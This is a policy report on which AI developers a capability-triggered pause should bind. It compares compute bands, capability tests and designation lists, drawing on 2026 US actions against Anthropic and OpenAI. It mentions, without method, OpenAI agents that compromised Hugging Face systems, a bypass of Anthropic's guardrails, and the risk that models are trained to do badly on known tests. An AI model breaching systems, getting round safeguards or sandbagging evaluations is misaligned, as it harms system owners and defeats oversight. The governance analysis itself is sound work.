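# Which AI developers a triggered pause should bind: compute bands, capability tests and designation lists

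## The decision a regulator faces when one developer crosses a threshold

Companies that build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, test them for dangerous abilities during training and before release. Several have published levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards or a halt. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal. OpenAI judged its new safeguards sufficient and, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), released the model two days later.

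None of OpenAI's rivals had to do anything when its model crossed the threshold. If a law had paused "the frontier" as soon as one developer's model did so, the pause would plainly have bound OpenAI. An official would have had to decide whether it also bound Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, a Chinese laboratory some months behind, or a start-up that adapts other people's models. That would have meant drawing up a list, or writing the test that produces one, with little knowledge of what the other companies were running in their data centres.

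The threshold is the stated level of dangerous capability that triggers the restriction when a model crosses it. The triggering developer is the company whose model first crosses the threshold, and the covered developers are the companies that the restriction then binds. A regulator can identify the triggering developer by testing one model well, but to choose the covered developers it must judge companies whose models may never have gone through the same tests.

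### Training compute, evaluations and open weights

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which computers adjust repeatedly until the model does its task well. The number of arithmetic operations this takes is the model's training compute, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The counts are so large that lawmakers write them as powers of ten; 10^25 is a one followed by twenty-five zeros. Training compute appeals to regulators because a developer can estimate it before training starts and nobody has to judge what the model can do. But two models with equal compute can differ a good deal in ability, and much depends on how a developer uses the operations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, distinguishes two stages: pretraining, in which a model learns to predict and so compress text, and reinforcement learning, which teaches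 it, among other things, to solve science problems and write code.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests for the worrying ability directly. OpenAI began with ExploitBench, a set of tasks in which a model must turn known software flaws into working attacks, and Astra scored 100%. Because Astra's training data might have included those flaws, the company built a new set from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on these than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two unreported flaws. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it built working attack chains against both. The benchmark results are for Astra with special access to its cyber abilities, which ordinary customers do not get. To learn whether a rival's model could do the same, a regulator would need comparable access and comparable effort at elicitation,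 the work of drawing out a model's full ability.

Most leading companies keep their models' weights on servers they control and sell access over the internet, so they can withdraw a model or limit what it will do. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model. Once people have copies, the developer cannot recall them, so an order to restrict access comes too late.

### The coordinated-pausing scheme

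The fullest early design for a triggered pause comes from two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023). Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers, or outside auditors, evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Whenever a model fails a set of evaluations, its developer stops training and fine-tuning it. The developer also pauses the development and deployment of similar models and holds back related research.
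3. Other developers receive notice, and they too pause similar models, restrict access to those they have already deployed, and hold back related research.
4. During the pause the triggering developer contains the model, works out why it failed and puts precautions in place.
5. Work resumes only when a safety threshold is met, which Alaga and Schuett suggest setting higher than the danger threshold that started the pause.

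The third step's effect on rivals depends on what "similar" means. Alaga and Schuett mention architecture, size, training data and compute as possible measures of similarity, but leave the choice of measures and the cut-offs to later research. Different measures would cover different models. A rival's model could be just as good at breaking into computers despite a different architecture and a smaller training run, while a model of the same size could lack that skill because its developer trained it for something else. The term "frontier models", to which the scheme is limited, is also loose. Borrowing from earlier work, Alaga and Schuett define these partly as models close to or above the average capability of the best existing ones, but they do not say how close a model must be.

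This gap mattered less in 2023 than it would in a statute, because three of the four versions of the scheme that Alaga and Schuett describe cover roughly whichever developers agree to take part. In the first, developers pause voluntarily under public pressure. In the second, they sign a contract with one another. In the third, they all hire the same auditor and promise to stop when the auditor reports a failure at any of them. Only in the fourth version, where the law requires evaluations and pauses, does somebody have to decide whether to cover companies that would rather stay out.

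The two researchers thought the shared auditor was the most promising version for the near term, with legal requirements to follow eventually. But they worried that a voluntary agreement among rivals to stop work could breach US and EU antitrust rules. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, raised the same doubt about a coordinated pause that Anthropic had floated. If companies cannot agree among themselves without legal risk, the state has to decide who must stop.

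### What companies lose when the list is wrong

A company asked to stop will want to know who else is stopping. Developers' own safety policies reflect this concern. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the risk had changed and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly. Anthropic moved in a similar direction in February 2026, when the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped an earlier pledge to pause if its safeguards fell short. Under the new version, the company would no longer hold back if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

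If a regulator leaves out one capable company and that company releases a dangerous model with weak protections, the other companies' published rules give them a reason to relax any safeguards the law does not fix. Leaders of these companies say openly that they feel this pressure. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that the company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, that this had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it had not known whether other laboratories worked to comparable standards. OpenAI has an interest in making this claim, but it fits the clauses above.

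### Freeze rules and ceiling rules

The list of developers matters more under a freeze rule than under a ceiling rule. A freeze rule requires named or defined developers to stop certain work at whatever point they have reached, while a ceiling rule forbids anyone to go beyond a set level.

Suppose a follower is four months behind the leader, both are advancing at the same speed, and a regulator freezes only the leader for six months. The follower draws level after four months and is two months ahead when the freeze ends. For those last two months, a company under no restriction has the most capable model in the world. If the freeze binds both, the follower stays four months behind, which protects the leader's position and may stop a company whose model was harmless. If the regulator instead sets a ceiling at the leader's present level, the follower reaches it after four months and stops.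 The leader loses its lead, but no developer goes past the danger point, and no official has to decide in advance whether the follower belongs to the frontier.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) includes a freeze as one of its proposals. As a stopgap, the government would halt all improvement of frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. It could do this by requiring companies to spend all their computing power on serving outside customers. The group concedes that companies might stockpile training data beforehand, and that staff would keep finding ways to run existing models more efficiently. Alaga and Schuett similarly worried that improvements saved up during a pause could produce a sudden jump when it ended.

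Most of the companies' own proposals are ceilings. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that laboratories adopt "common limits" and commit not to cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor their models had reached a set milestone. He would base the limits on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and other measurements. Altman and Brockman took up the idea using the term perplexity, which expresses the same quantity as pretraining loss.

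A ceiling by itself determines which developers are bound, but the regulator must watch everyone who might reach it, including companies that have never come near it, and needs a measure that works for all of them. Loss is a doubtful measure. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to Pachocki and called loss an excellent research tool, but pointed out that it does not depend on the reinforcement-learning stage. A company could therefore stay under a loss limit while its models kept getting better at writing or attacking code. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Pachocki himself admits the figure is hard to compare between laboratories, that outsiders cannot check OpenAI's numbers, and that the Altman and Brockman essay names nobody to verify compliance.

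Somebody must still choose which developers to inspect, but a mistake there does the company less harm. A harmless firm loses some time and privacy if it is inspected, but it loses its development programme under a freeze.

### Binding a model or binding a company

A restriction can apply to a particular model or to the company that makes it. Alaga and Schuett's scheme mostly restricts models, because it pauses the failed model and those that resemble it, but its ban on publishing related research can only bind people and firms. An order on a particular model is also hard to define because models change. Alaga and Schuett note that the version of GPT-4 that outside auditors examined differed from the one OpenAI deployed, and developers keep updating models after release.

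An order against a single model would leave its developer free to train successors. OpenAI says that before releasing Astra it paused some frontier training for two weeks, after a July incident in which its agents compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It then held back larger reinforcement-learning runs for future versions of Astra until 28 August. An order against Astra alone would not have stopped those runs, which would presumably have produced a more capable model.

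Binding the company closes that gap and catches unreleased work, but it also covers products that have nothing to do with the danger. A law can combine the two approaches. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft federal bill, circulated in Congress by Anthropic, that would place general duties on large companies but let a federal judge halt a single model that posed a grave and near-term risk.

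### The two errors

The regulator can err by leaving a developer off the list when it has the dangerous capability or is about to gain it, or by pausing a developer when neither is true.

Let *p* be the chance that a given rival has the capability or will reach it before the pause ends, *H* the expected harm if it does and the pause doesn't cover it, and *C* the cost of stopping it if it does not. The expected harm of leaving the rival out is *pH* and the expected cost of covering it is (1 − *p*)*C*, so covering it is better whenever *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *H*). If *H* is fifty times *C*, a regulator should cover any rival with more than about a 2% chance of being dangerous. If *H* is only three times *C*, the chance must be more than 25%. These numbers are illustrations, and nobody has good estimates of *H*. But the formula shows that the length of the list should depend on the threshold,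 because a capability that could kill thousands justifies covering companies that a milder one would not.

*H* also depends on who else is on the list. Alaga and Schuett warn that, in a voluntary pause, one developer who stays out might be enough to cause severe harm. If the danger is a single release that criminals can use, one omission may make most of the other developers' restraint useless. If the aim is to slow the whole field, a pause that misses one developer still gains some time. Foreign developers are the hardest case, because a national regulator may have no power over them. The AI Futures Project argues that an American slowdown would also slow China, since Chinese companies would have less capable American models to imitate or steal. That seems right, but the pause still would not bind those companies.

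The second error is easier to see and will have louder critics. Alaga and Schuett expect that a paused developer could lose millions or even billions of dollars in revenue, and its place in the market. They add that false alarms may lead people to discount later warnings. They also describe two ways of abusing the trigger. A leader might dishonestly set off a pause to hold its competitors back, and a laggard might want one in order to catch up. The number of developers on the list affects which of them would benefit. A wide pause preserves the leader's advantage, while one that binds only the leader and perhaps its nearest rival gives the laggard time to catch up.

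### Calls for pacing, and the law as of December 2026

Demand for a way to slow AI development grew quickly in the second half of 2026. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) covered the letter alongside the Hugging Face breach, after which Altman also said that development might have to slow.

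In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators get employee-like access to each company, followed by coordination among companies in democratic countries and then with authoritarian governments. He said that pacing did not mean halting training, and that some forms of industry coordination would need government support because of legal obstacles. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlined a law instead. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the law would bind only frontier firms. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds, and regulators could block the training or deployment of a model that passed one without matching gains in safety. Amodei proposed no values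 for the thresholds. The commentator thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubted that the testing and auditing rules would be effective, and pressed Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if it included all relevant parties.

No law known to be in force in early December 2026 requires developers to act on a rival's finding. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Tam's *United States*, a survey from late November, notes that several bills in Congress would create ways to suspend or shut down dangerous systems and that none has passed. One of them, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would halt all developers' work on systems trained with at least 10^25 operations until a new federal department had its staff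 and safety rules in place, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The pause would apply whether or not any model had failed a test.

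## Restricting models one at a time: the United States from June to August 2026

In June 2026 the US government forced one developer to withdraw its two newest models, and two weeks later it asked that developer's main rival to hold back a new release. No statute linked the two decisions, and both concerned access to models rather than training. Even so, this is the closest real example of a restriction extending from one developer to another because of what their models could do.

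### The letter to Anthropic

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get an export licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Both products run on the same underlying model, according to a Reuters report in TechCentral. Fable 5 is the public version, and Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 that evening without specific details of the security concern, and the company had to switch both products off for every customer. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman explained for Reuters that Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available.

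In what export lawyers call an "is-informed" letter, the Commerce Department tells a single company that it needs a licence for something that no published rule had restricted. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. The department keeps the letters private and often follows them with a public rule. The letters appeal to officials who want to act quickly because they take effect on arrival and need no rule-making.

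This letter covered every non-American in the world, whereas such letters usually cover a few named buyers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds that Lutnick gave. One was a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation against exports that might end up with the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The law firm found no precedent for treating an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The department had also told companies in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website, that remote access to software was not an export. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued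 to have the directive set aside.

The government worried that Anthropic's guardrails did not hold. According to press reports cited by Mayer Brown, a US company had told senior officials that researchers had bypassed the guardrails and could use the model's full ability to find unknown software flaws and write working attacks. Officials feared that foreign military intelligence would do the same. Mayer Brown thought this fear had a factual basis, given the model's reported offensive abilities, but knew of no earlier case in which such a fear had justified a licence requirement for all foreigners everywhere.

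Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities at issue were minor and common to other AI models, and it named OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as one of the public models with comparable capability. If the company was right, Commerce had restricted one developer for a danger that several posed. There is no public record of any order against GPT-5.5. Just Security wrote that it was unclear why officials had singled out Anthropic, and noted speculation that the Pentagon's February designation of the company as a supply-chain risk had contributed.

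Lutnick first relaxed the order on 26 June, when he exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. This let Anthropic release the model to more than 100 US institutions, as Albergotti and Smith (2026) reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, remained unavailable. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that two weeks of work with the company had ensured Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Fable 5 had been unavailable for nineteen days when it returned worldwide on 1 July, while Mythos 5 remained limited to selected US organisations.

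### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI had planned to launch its GPT-5.6 models publicly on 26 June. It showed officials its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand, and at their request it released the models that day only to a small group of partners whose names it shared with the government. Sam Altman, in remarks quoted by TechCentral, did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers." OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step and said it should not become the standard. After further testing and meetings, the administration approved a broad launch, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July.

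Nobody has reported a letter to OpenAI or any other legal order. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that none was needed, because what had happened to Anthropic served as an implicit threat. OpenAI said that cooperating offered the best path to broader availability "in the coming weeks". The two accounts are compatible, since a company that had just seen its rival's products disappear overnight could reasonably prefer two weeks with a few customers to risking the same outcome.

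Anthropic lost products that people were already using, everywhere and without warning, while OpenAI delayed a new one by thirteen days. This is partly because officials saw GPT-5.6 before its launch but acted only after Fable 5 had launched. The form of the restriction also matters, because Anthropic or its customers could ask a court to strike down the letter, whereas OpenAI accepted a request, which leaves very little to sue over.

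### Were the models alike?

The clearest claim that officials compared the two firms' models is one sentence in Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. She wrote in Fortune on 29 July that OpenAI had to delay its full rollout after officials "determined" that GPT-5.6 showed capabilities similar to those that prompted the Anthropic restrictions. She named no official and described no test. OpenAI's 26 June announcement mentioned the government's request but no such finding.

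OpenAI itself said in late June that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the new models, was competitive with Anthropic's Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express. This gives the officials' reported view some support, but Mythos Preview came before Mythos 5, and the result is OpenAI's own figure on one benchmark.

A bigger difficulty is that the problem with Fable 5 was a way to bypass its guardrails. Two models can be equally good at attacking computers but have safeguards of very different strength. To justify treating GPT-5.6 as equivalent, officials would have had to attack the safeguards of both models with similar effort. They may have done so in the additional testing before 9 July, but they have published nothing about it. Anthropic has also warned that making any model fully robust against such bypasses is "probably impossible". If so, a rule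 triggered by the discovery of a bypass would eventually apply to every developer whose model is good at attacking computers.

Even less is known about how officials treated Google, Meta and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department signed agreements in May to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could examine models from most of the field. On 8 July, the day before GPT-5.6 opened, Elon Musk announced that his company was making its leading model, Grok 4.5, available to the public. There is no public record of a letter, a request or a delay for Grok 4.5, or for any Google or Meta model that summer. Officials may have tested these models and found them weaker, or they may never have made the comparison. If Grok 4.5 was as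 good at attacking computers as GPT-5.6, holding back GPT-5.6 achieved very little.

### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an order that pointed to a more systematic way of choosing models. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and to determine the threshold at which a model should count as a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the determination after consulting other officials. Read strictly, the order has him set only the threshold, but Rosen and O'Brien, in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, take it to mean that he also decides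 which models cross it.

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a company could ask whether a model in development counted as covered, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help select those partners. Trump specified that this part of the order does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. The order also creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer who disagrees with the NSA's Director cannot rely on it in court. Another article in Just Security points out that a compulsory scheme would have needed a new law or an existing statutory power, which the order does not invoke.

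One advantage of the order over the June interventions is that its single benchmark and threshold treat every developer who submits a model alike, and officials can apply them without judging whose model resembles whose. The order would bind by level of capability, much as a ceiling rule does, but a developer can escape it by not taking part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of coverage gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the criteria are too narrow, and notes that the order leaves "covered frontier model" undefined. Rosen and O'Brien, who welcomed the order as a foundation, wanted the test to cover biological, chemical and nuclear risks and the automation of AI research as well as cyberattack, and to include models that a company uses internally and never releases.

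The White House said on 3 August that it had completed the framework by the deadline, and went through it with invited companies the next day. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia among the companies that met officials. The public knows the framework's contents only through people who spoke to reporters. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), a covered frontier model is a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but neither of the last two terms has a clear definition. This excludes open-weight models from the review, and probably many companies with less advanced systems. Officials encouraged developers to submit models as close as possible to public release.

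That last piece of advice does not cover the internal systems that worried Rosen and O'Brien. According to Nolan, the OpenAI agents behind July's Hugging Face breach ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research system that OpenAI never meant to release. A review of products nearing launch would have missed the research system.

Later disclosures added little. In September, Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that officials had not let attendees scan or photograph the final document, so companies were more or less relying on memory. One source described the definition of a covered model as the government telling industry "you know what I mean". A White House official said only that work with companies on implementation was continuing. When Conner (2026) returned to the subject on 13 October in *The Many Open Questions About the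 Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, the framework was still unpublished and it remained unclear which models it covered.

The Commerce Department's testing centre, which might have supplied public comparisons between models, had also stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press report in November that N+ ran in Spanish as *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*. The report found that the centre had no permanent head and had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

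### Speed against fair procedure

The administration's case for acting firm by firm rests on urgency. It believed it had learned of a way to turn a widely available model into a hacking tool, and it closed off access within hours. Drafting a rule for the whole industry would have taken far longer and would have revealed the weakness to foreign intelligence services. Commerce Department spokesman Benno Kass said officials had worked to keep America the global leader in AI "while safeguarding our security", as Fortune (2026) reported. Keeping the tests secret is also defensible, because a developer who knows the questions can train a model to do well or badly on them, and the questions may describe real attacks.

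De Mooy, a policy consultant, accepts in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* that security review before release is reasonable and that some technical detail should stay classified. But she objects that officials kept far more than the tests secret. She notes that export-control rules have for decades stated the figures that bring a product within their scope, such as the bit length of an encryption key, so developers could work out their own obligations even though the government's methods of assessment stayed classified. Nothing comparable exists for AI models, and a company planning a training run cannot predict whether officials will want to review the result. The White House did not answer when Semafor asked why it was keeping the framework private.

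This secrecy also favours the companies that officials have briefed. People in the industry told Semafor that other firms may stay out of the review because they don't know enough about it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies that had read the rules were the big ones, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. Under a triggered pause, the firms without briefings could instead have the advantage, because officials may forget to restrict a developer they have never met.

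Without a published standard, nobody can rule out favouritism. The left-leaning Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but it fears that a president could hold back one company's model while letting a competitor release a similar one. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation also criticised the method. Its *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day OpenAI limited GPT-5.6, called the executive order an involuntary preapproval regime in practice. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) objected on commercial grounds that the limits threatened to slow American firms and help Chinese ones sell competing models.

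The lack of an appeal seems the most serious defect, because it removes the best check on the others. Anthropic received no explanation it could rebut and had no procedure for presenting GPT-5.5 as evidence. De Mooy asks for written reasons, a specified way to get a restriction lifted, and an appeal to a separate government authority. She also wants reviews to end in release by default if officials run out of time. Commerce could still have acted on 12 June under these rules, but officials would have had to defend the order within days and explain why it applied only to Anthropic.

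Two later proposals would keep the speed of these restrictions but make them less arbitrary. Mayer Brown suggests that once the department knows which technical features concern it, it could publish a control that applies to every developer, in a holding category of the export list. In Congress, the American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would make NSA review of covered models compulsory before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30 more, and that the developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The Commerce Department would still have to define covered models by regulation.

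## Screening developers by training compute

A training compute limit would spare developers the guesswork of the unpublished 2026 framework, because they can estimate a run's operations beforehand and count them during training. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, accepts that a rule based directly on dangerous capabilities would be better targeted, but points out that people often learn what a model can do only after training or even releasing it.

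Compute also narrows the field, because few firms can afford much of it. Belfield expected the largest runs to cost billions and then tens of billions of dollars, beyond the reach of any university, start-up or open-source group, and thought regulators could concentrate on five to ten very large companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimated the computing capacity that five leading developers used in December 2025, in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. OpenAI had about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's superintelligence laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) 0.6 million. These totals include capacity used to serve customers. Some are very uncertain, and Google DeepMind's could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

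### Estimating a training run

To estimate a run from its hardware, multiply the number of chips by each chip's peak speed, by the share of that speed the run achieves (its utilisation), and by the running time in seconds. Suppose a developer uses 100,000 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations a second, which is roughly the speed of an H100, at 35% utilisation. Together they perform

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 = 3.5 × 10^19 operations a second.

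Dividing 10^26 by this rate gives about 2.9 million seconds, so the run passes 10^26 operations in about 33 days.

Utilisation is the hardest of these numbers for an outsider to guess. Epoch AI's study of what drives the growth of training compute had utilisation figures for only 22 models. The run in the example would take 23 days at 50% utilisation and 58 days at 20%. The developer can measure its own utilisation, so its estimate should be much better than anyone else's.

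The other method starts from the model's design. Training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or fragment of a word) in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of data therefore takes about

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

Epoch AI estimates that Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 floating-point operations to train Llama 3.1-405B. An annex to the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose AI models covers both hardware-based and architecture-based methods of estimating training compute. A regulator who obtains both estimates can check one against the other.

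The same hardware calculation helps identify which developers could catch up during a pause. If the triggering model used 5 × 10^26 operations, 100,000 chips could perform that many in about 165 days. A company with about 90,000 such chips to spare could do it within a six-month pause, and each of the five developers above had several times that number at the end of 2025. Smaller clusters could also do it by running for longer. Epoch AI found that training times for leading language models have grown by about 1.4 times a year, and gives economic reasons for a limit of about nine months.

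### Absolute and frontier-relative bands

An absolute compute band covers every model trained with more than a fixed number of operations. The European Union presumes that models above 10^25 pose systemic risk, and American laws have used 10^26. A frontier-relative band rises as developers train larger models. It might cover, for example, every model within a factor of ten of the largest run so far. A factor of ten is one order of magnitude, so half an order is a factor of about 3.2 and one and a half orders about 32. A relative band can also be based on rank. In its database, Epoch AI counts a model as frontier if it was among the top ten by training compute when it was released.

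An absolute band is easier to obey, because a developer needs to know only its own training compute, but it becomes outdated quickly. In 2024 Belfield wrote that no training run had yet reached 10^26. In February 2025 xAI released Grok-3, which Epoch AI estimates used 4.6 × 10^26. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If the leading run is 5 × 10^26, it is five times a fixed line at 10^26. At that growth rate, the leading run would be 25 times the line after one more year and 125 times after two.

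Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models each kind of band would cover. They started from the total computing power available for AI and assumed that it would grow about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of a detailed outside forecast of 3.4 and a historical rate of 6.3, with three times as much weight on the lower figure. They assigned 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the next two years. Each year's largest run took a randomly drawn share of the training compute, mostly between 5% and 50%. They divided the training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions of 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of it. The table gives the median of 1,000 simulations and, in brackets, the range that contains the middle 90% of results.

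| Models covered | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25, total so far | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26, total so far | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Within 0.5 orders of the largest run, new that year | 6 (3–14) | 7 (2–16) | 8 (3–15) | 8 (3–17) |
| Within 1 order, new that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |
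| Within 1.5 orders, new that year | 20 (12–39) | 22 (11–46) | 24 (11–50) | 23 (11–55) |

The absolute rows count all models released so far, while the relative rows count only new ones, which exaggerates the contrast. Subtracting each year's median from the next year's gives roughly 17 new models above 10^26 in 2026 and 34 in 2028. About 15 new models each year fall within a factor of ten of the largest run, so the two bands cover similar numbers of new models now, but the absolute band covers more later.

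Much of that steadiness comes from the method. Kumar and Manning assume that compute will keep dividing among size classes, measured relative to the largest run, as it did before 2024. Under that assumption, the number of models near the largest run can hardly show a trend. The actual number within a factor of ten of the largest run varied more, and they count 7 models in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. All four counts fall within the ranges their method gives for those years, which they treat as considerable evidence for the forecast. But this was an easy test to pass, because they had fitted the method to data from the same years and the range for 2023 ran from 5 to 35.

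Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), published a month later, forecasts a fairly similar absolute count, with a median of about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and scenarios ranging from 10 to 80. It forecasts far fewer models near the leader, with a median of 11 a year by 2030 after annual growth of 11%. That growth rate implies six or seven in 2025, half of Kumar and Manning's figure.

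Later training runs only partly match the forecasts. In mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models that probably used at least 10^25 operations. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts were 23 for the end of 2024 and 45 for the end of 2025, which implies 34 at mid-2025. Their forecast for the largest models looks less accurate. Their median for the end of 2026 is two models above 10^27, though their range allows for none. A summary page that Epoch AI still carried in September 2026 lists xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26. With fivefold annual growth, a developer should have passed 2 × 10^27 by July 2026.

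Developers may have done larger training runs without disclosing them, or used their new chips for other things. The page may also be out of date, since the largest data centre it lists has less than half the capacity of the largest on Epoch's November dashboard. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, found that developers of the most capable systems increasingly withhold parameter counts and dataset sizes. Outsiders need those numbers to estimate a run's compute from a model's design, so they can no longer count the models above 10^26 with much confidence.

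### What each band covers after a trigger at 5 × 10^26

Suppose a model that used 5 × 10^26 operations crosses a threshold. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list has compute estimates for 25 of its 33 models. It omits later models but is enough to show how much the choice of band matters.

| Band | Lowest compute covered | Models | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 0.5 orders of the trigger | 1.6 × 10^26 | 1 | xAI |
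| Absolute, 10^26 | 10^26 | 2 | xAI, Anthropic |
| Within 1 order | 5 × 10^25 | 6 | the above, OpenAI, Google, Meta |
| Within 1.5 orders | 1.6 × 10^25 | 19 | the above, Mistral, Nvidia, ByteDance, Zhipu |
| Absolute, 10^25 | 10^25 | 25 | the above, Huawei, Aramco, Inflection |

The number of developers grows more slowly than the number of models, because the big companies each have several models. This helps a regulator who wants to bind companies, and it makes Kumar and Manning's forecasts less alarming than they look.

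The table also shows that whether a developer falls within a band can depend on uncertain or missing estimates. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, just misses the narrowest band, but Epoch AI labels that figure speculative and thinks the true value is probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. OpenAI falls outside the 10^26 band because of an imprecise estimate for GPT-4.5. Google is within a factor of ten only because of Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a 2023 model exactly at the cutoff. Epoch AI has no figure for the much later Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it believes that model passed 10^25.

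Whether a pause covers a developer such as Google should depend on its recent models, not one from 2023. Kumar and Manning describe a rule that would reset its threshold every three months, covering any new model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used for the largest model in existence when the period began. A regulator running a pause would also want to include unfinished and unreleased models, which neither forecast counts.

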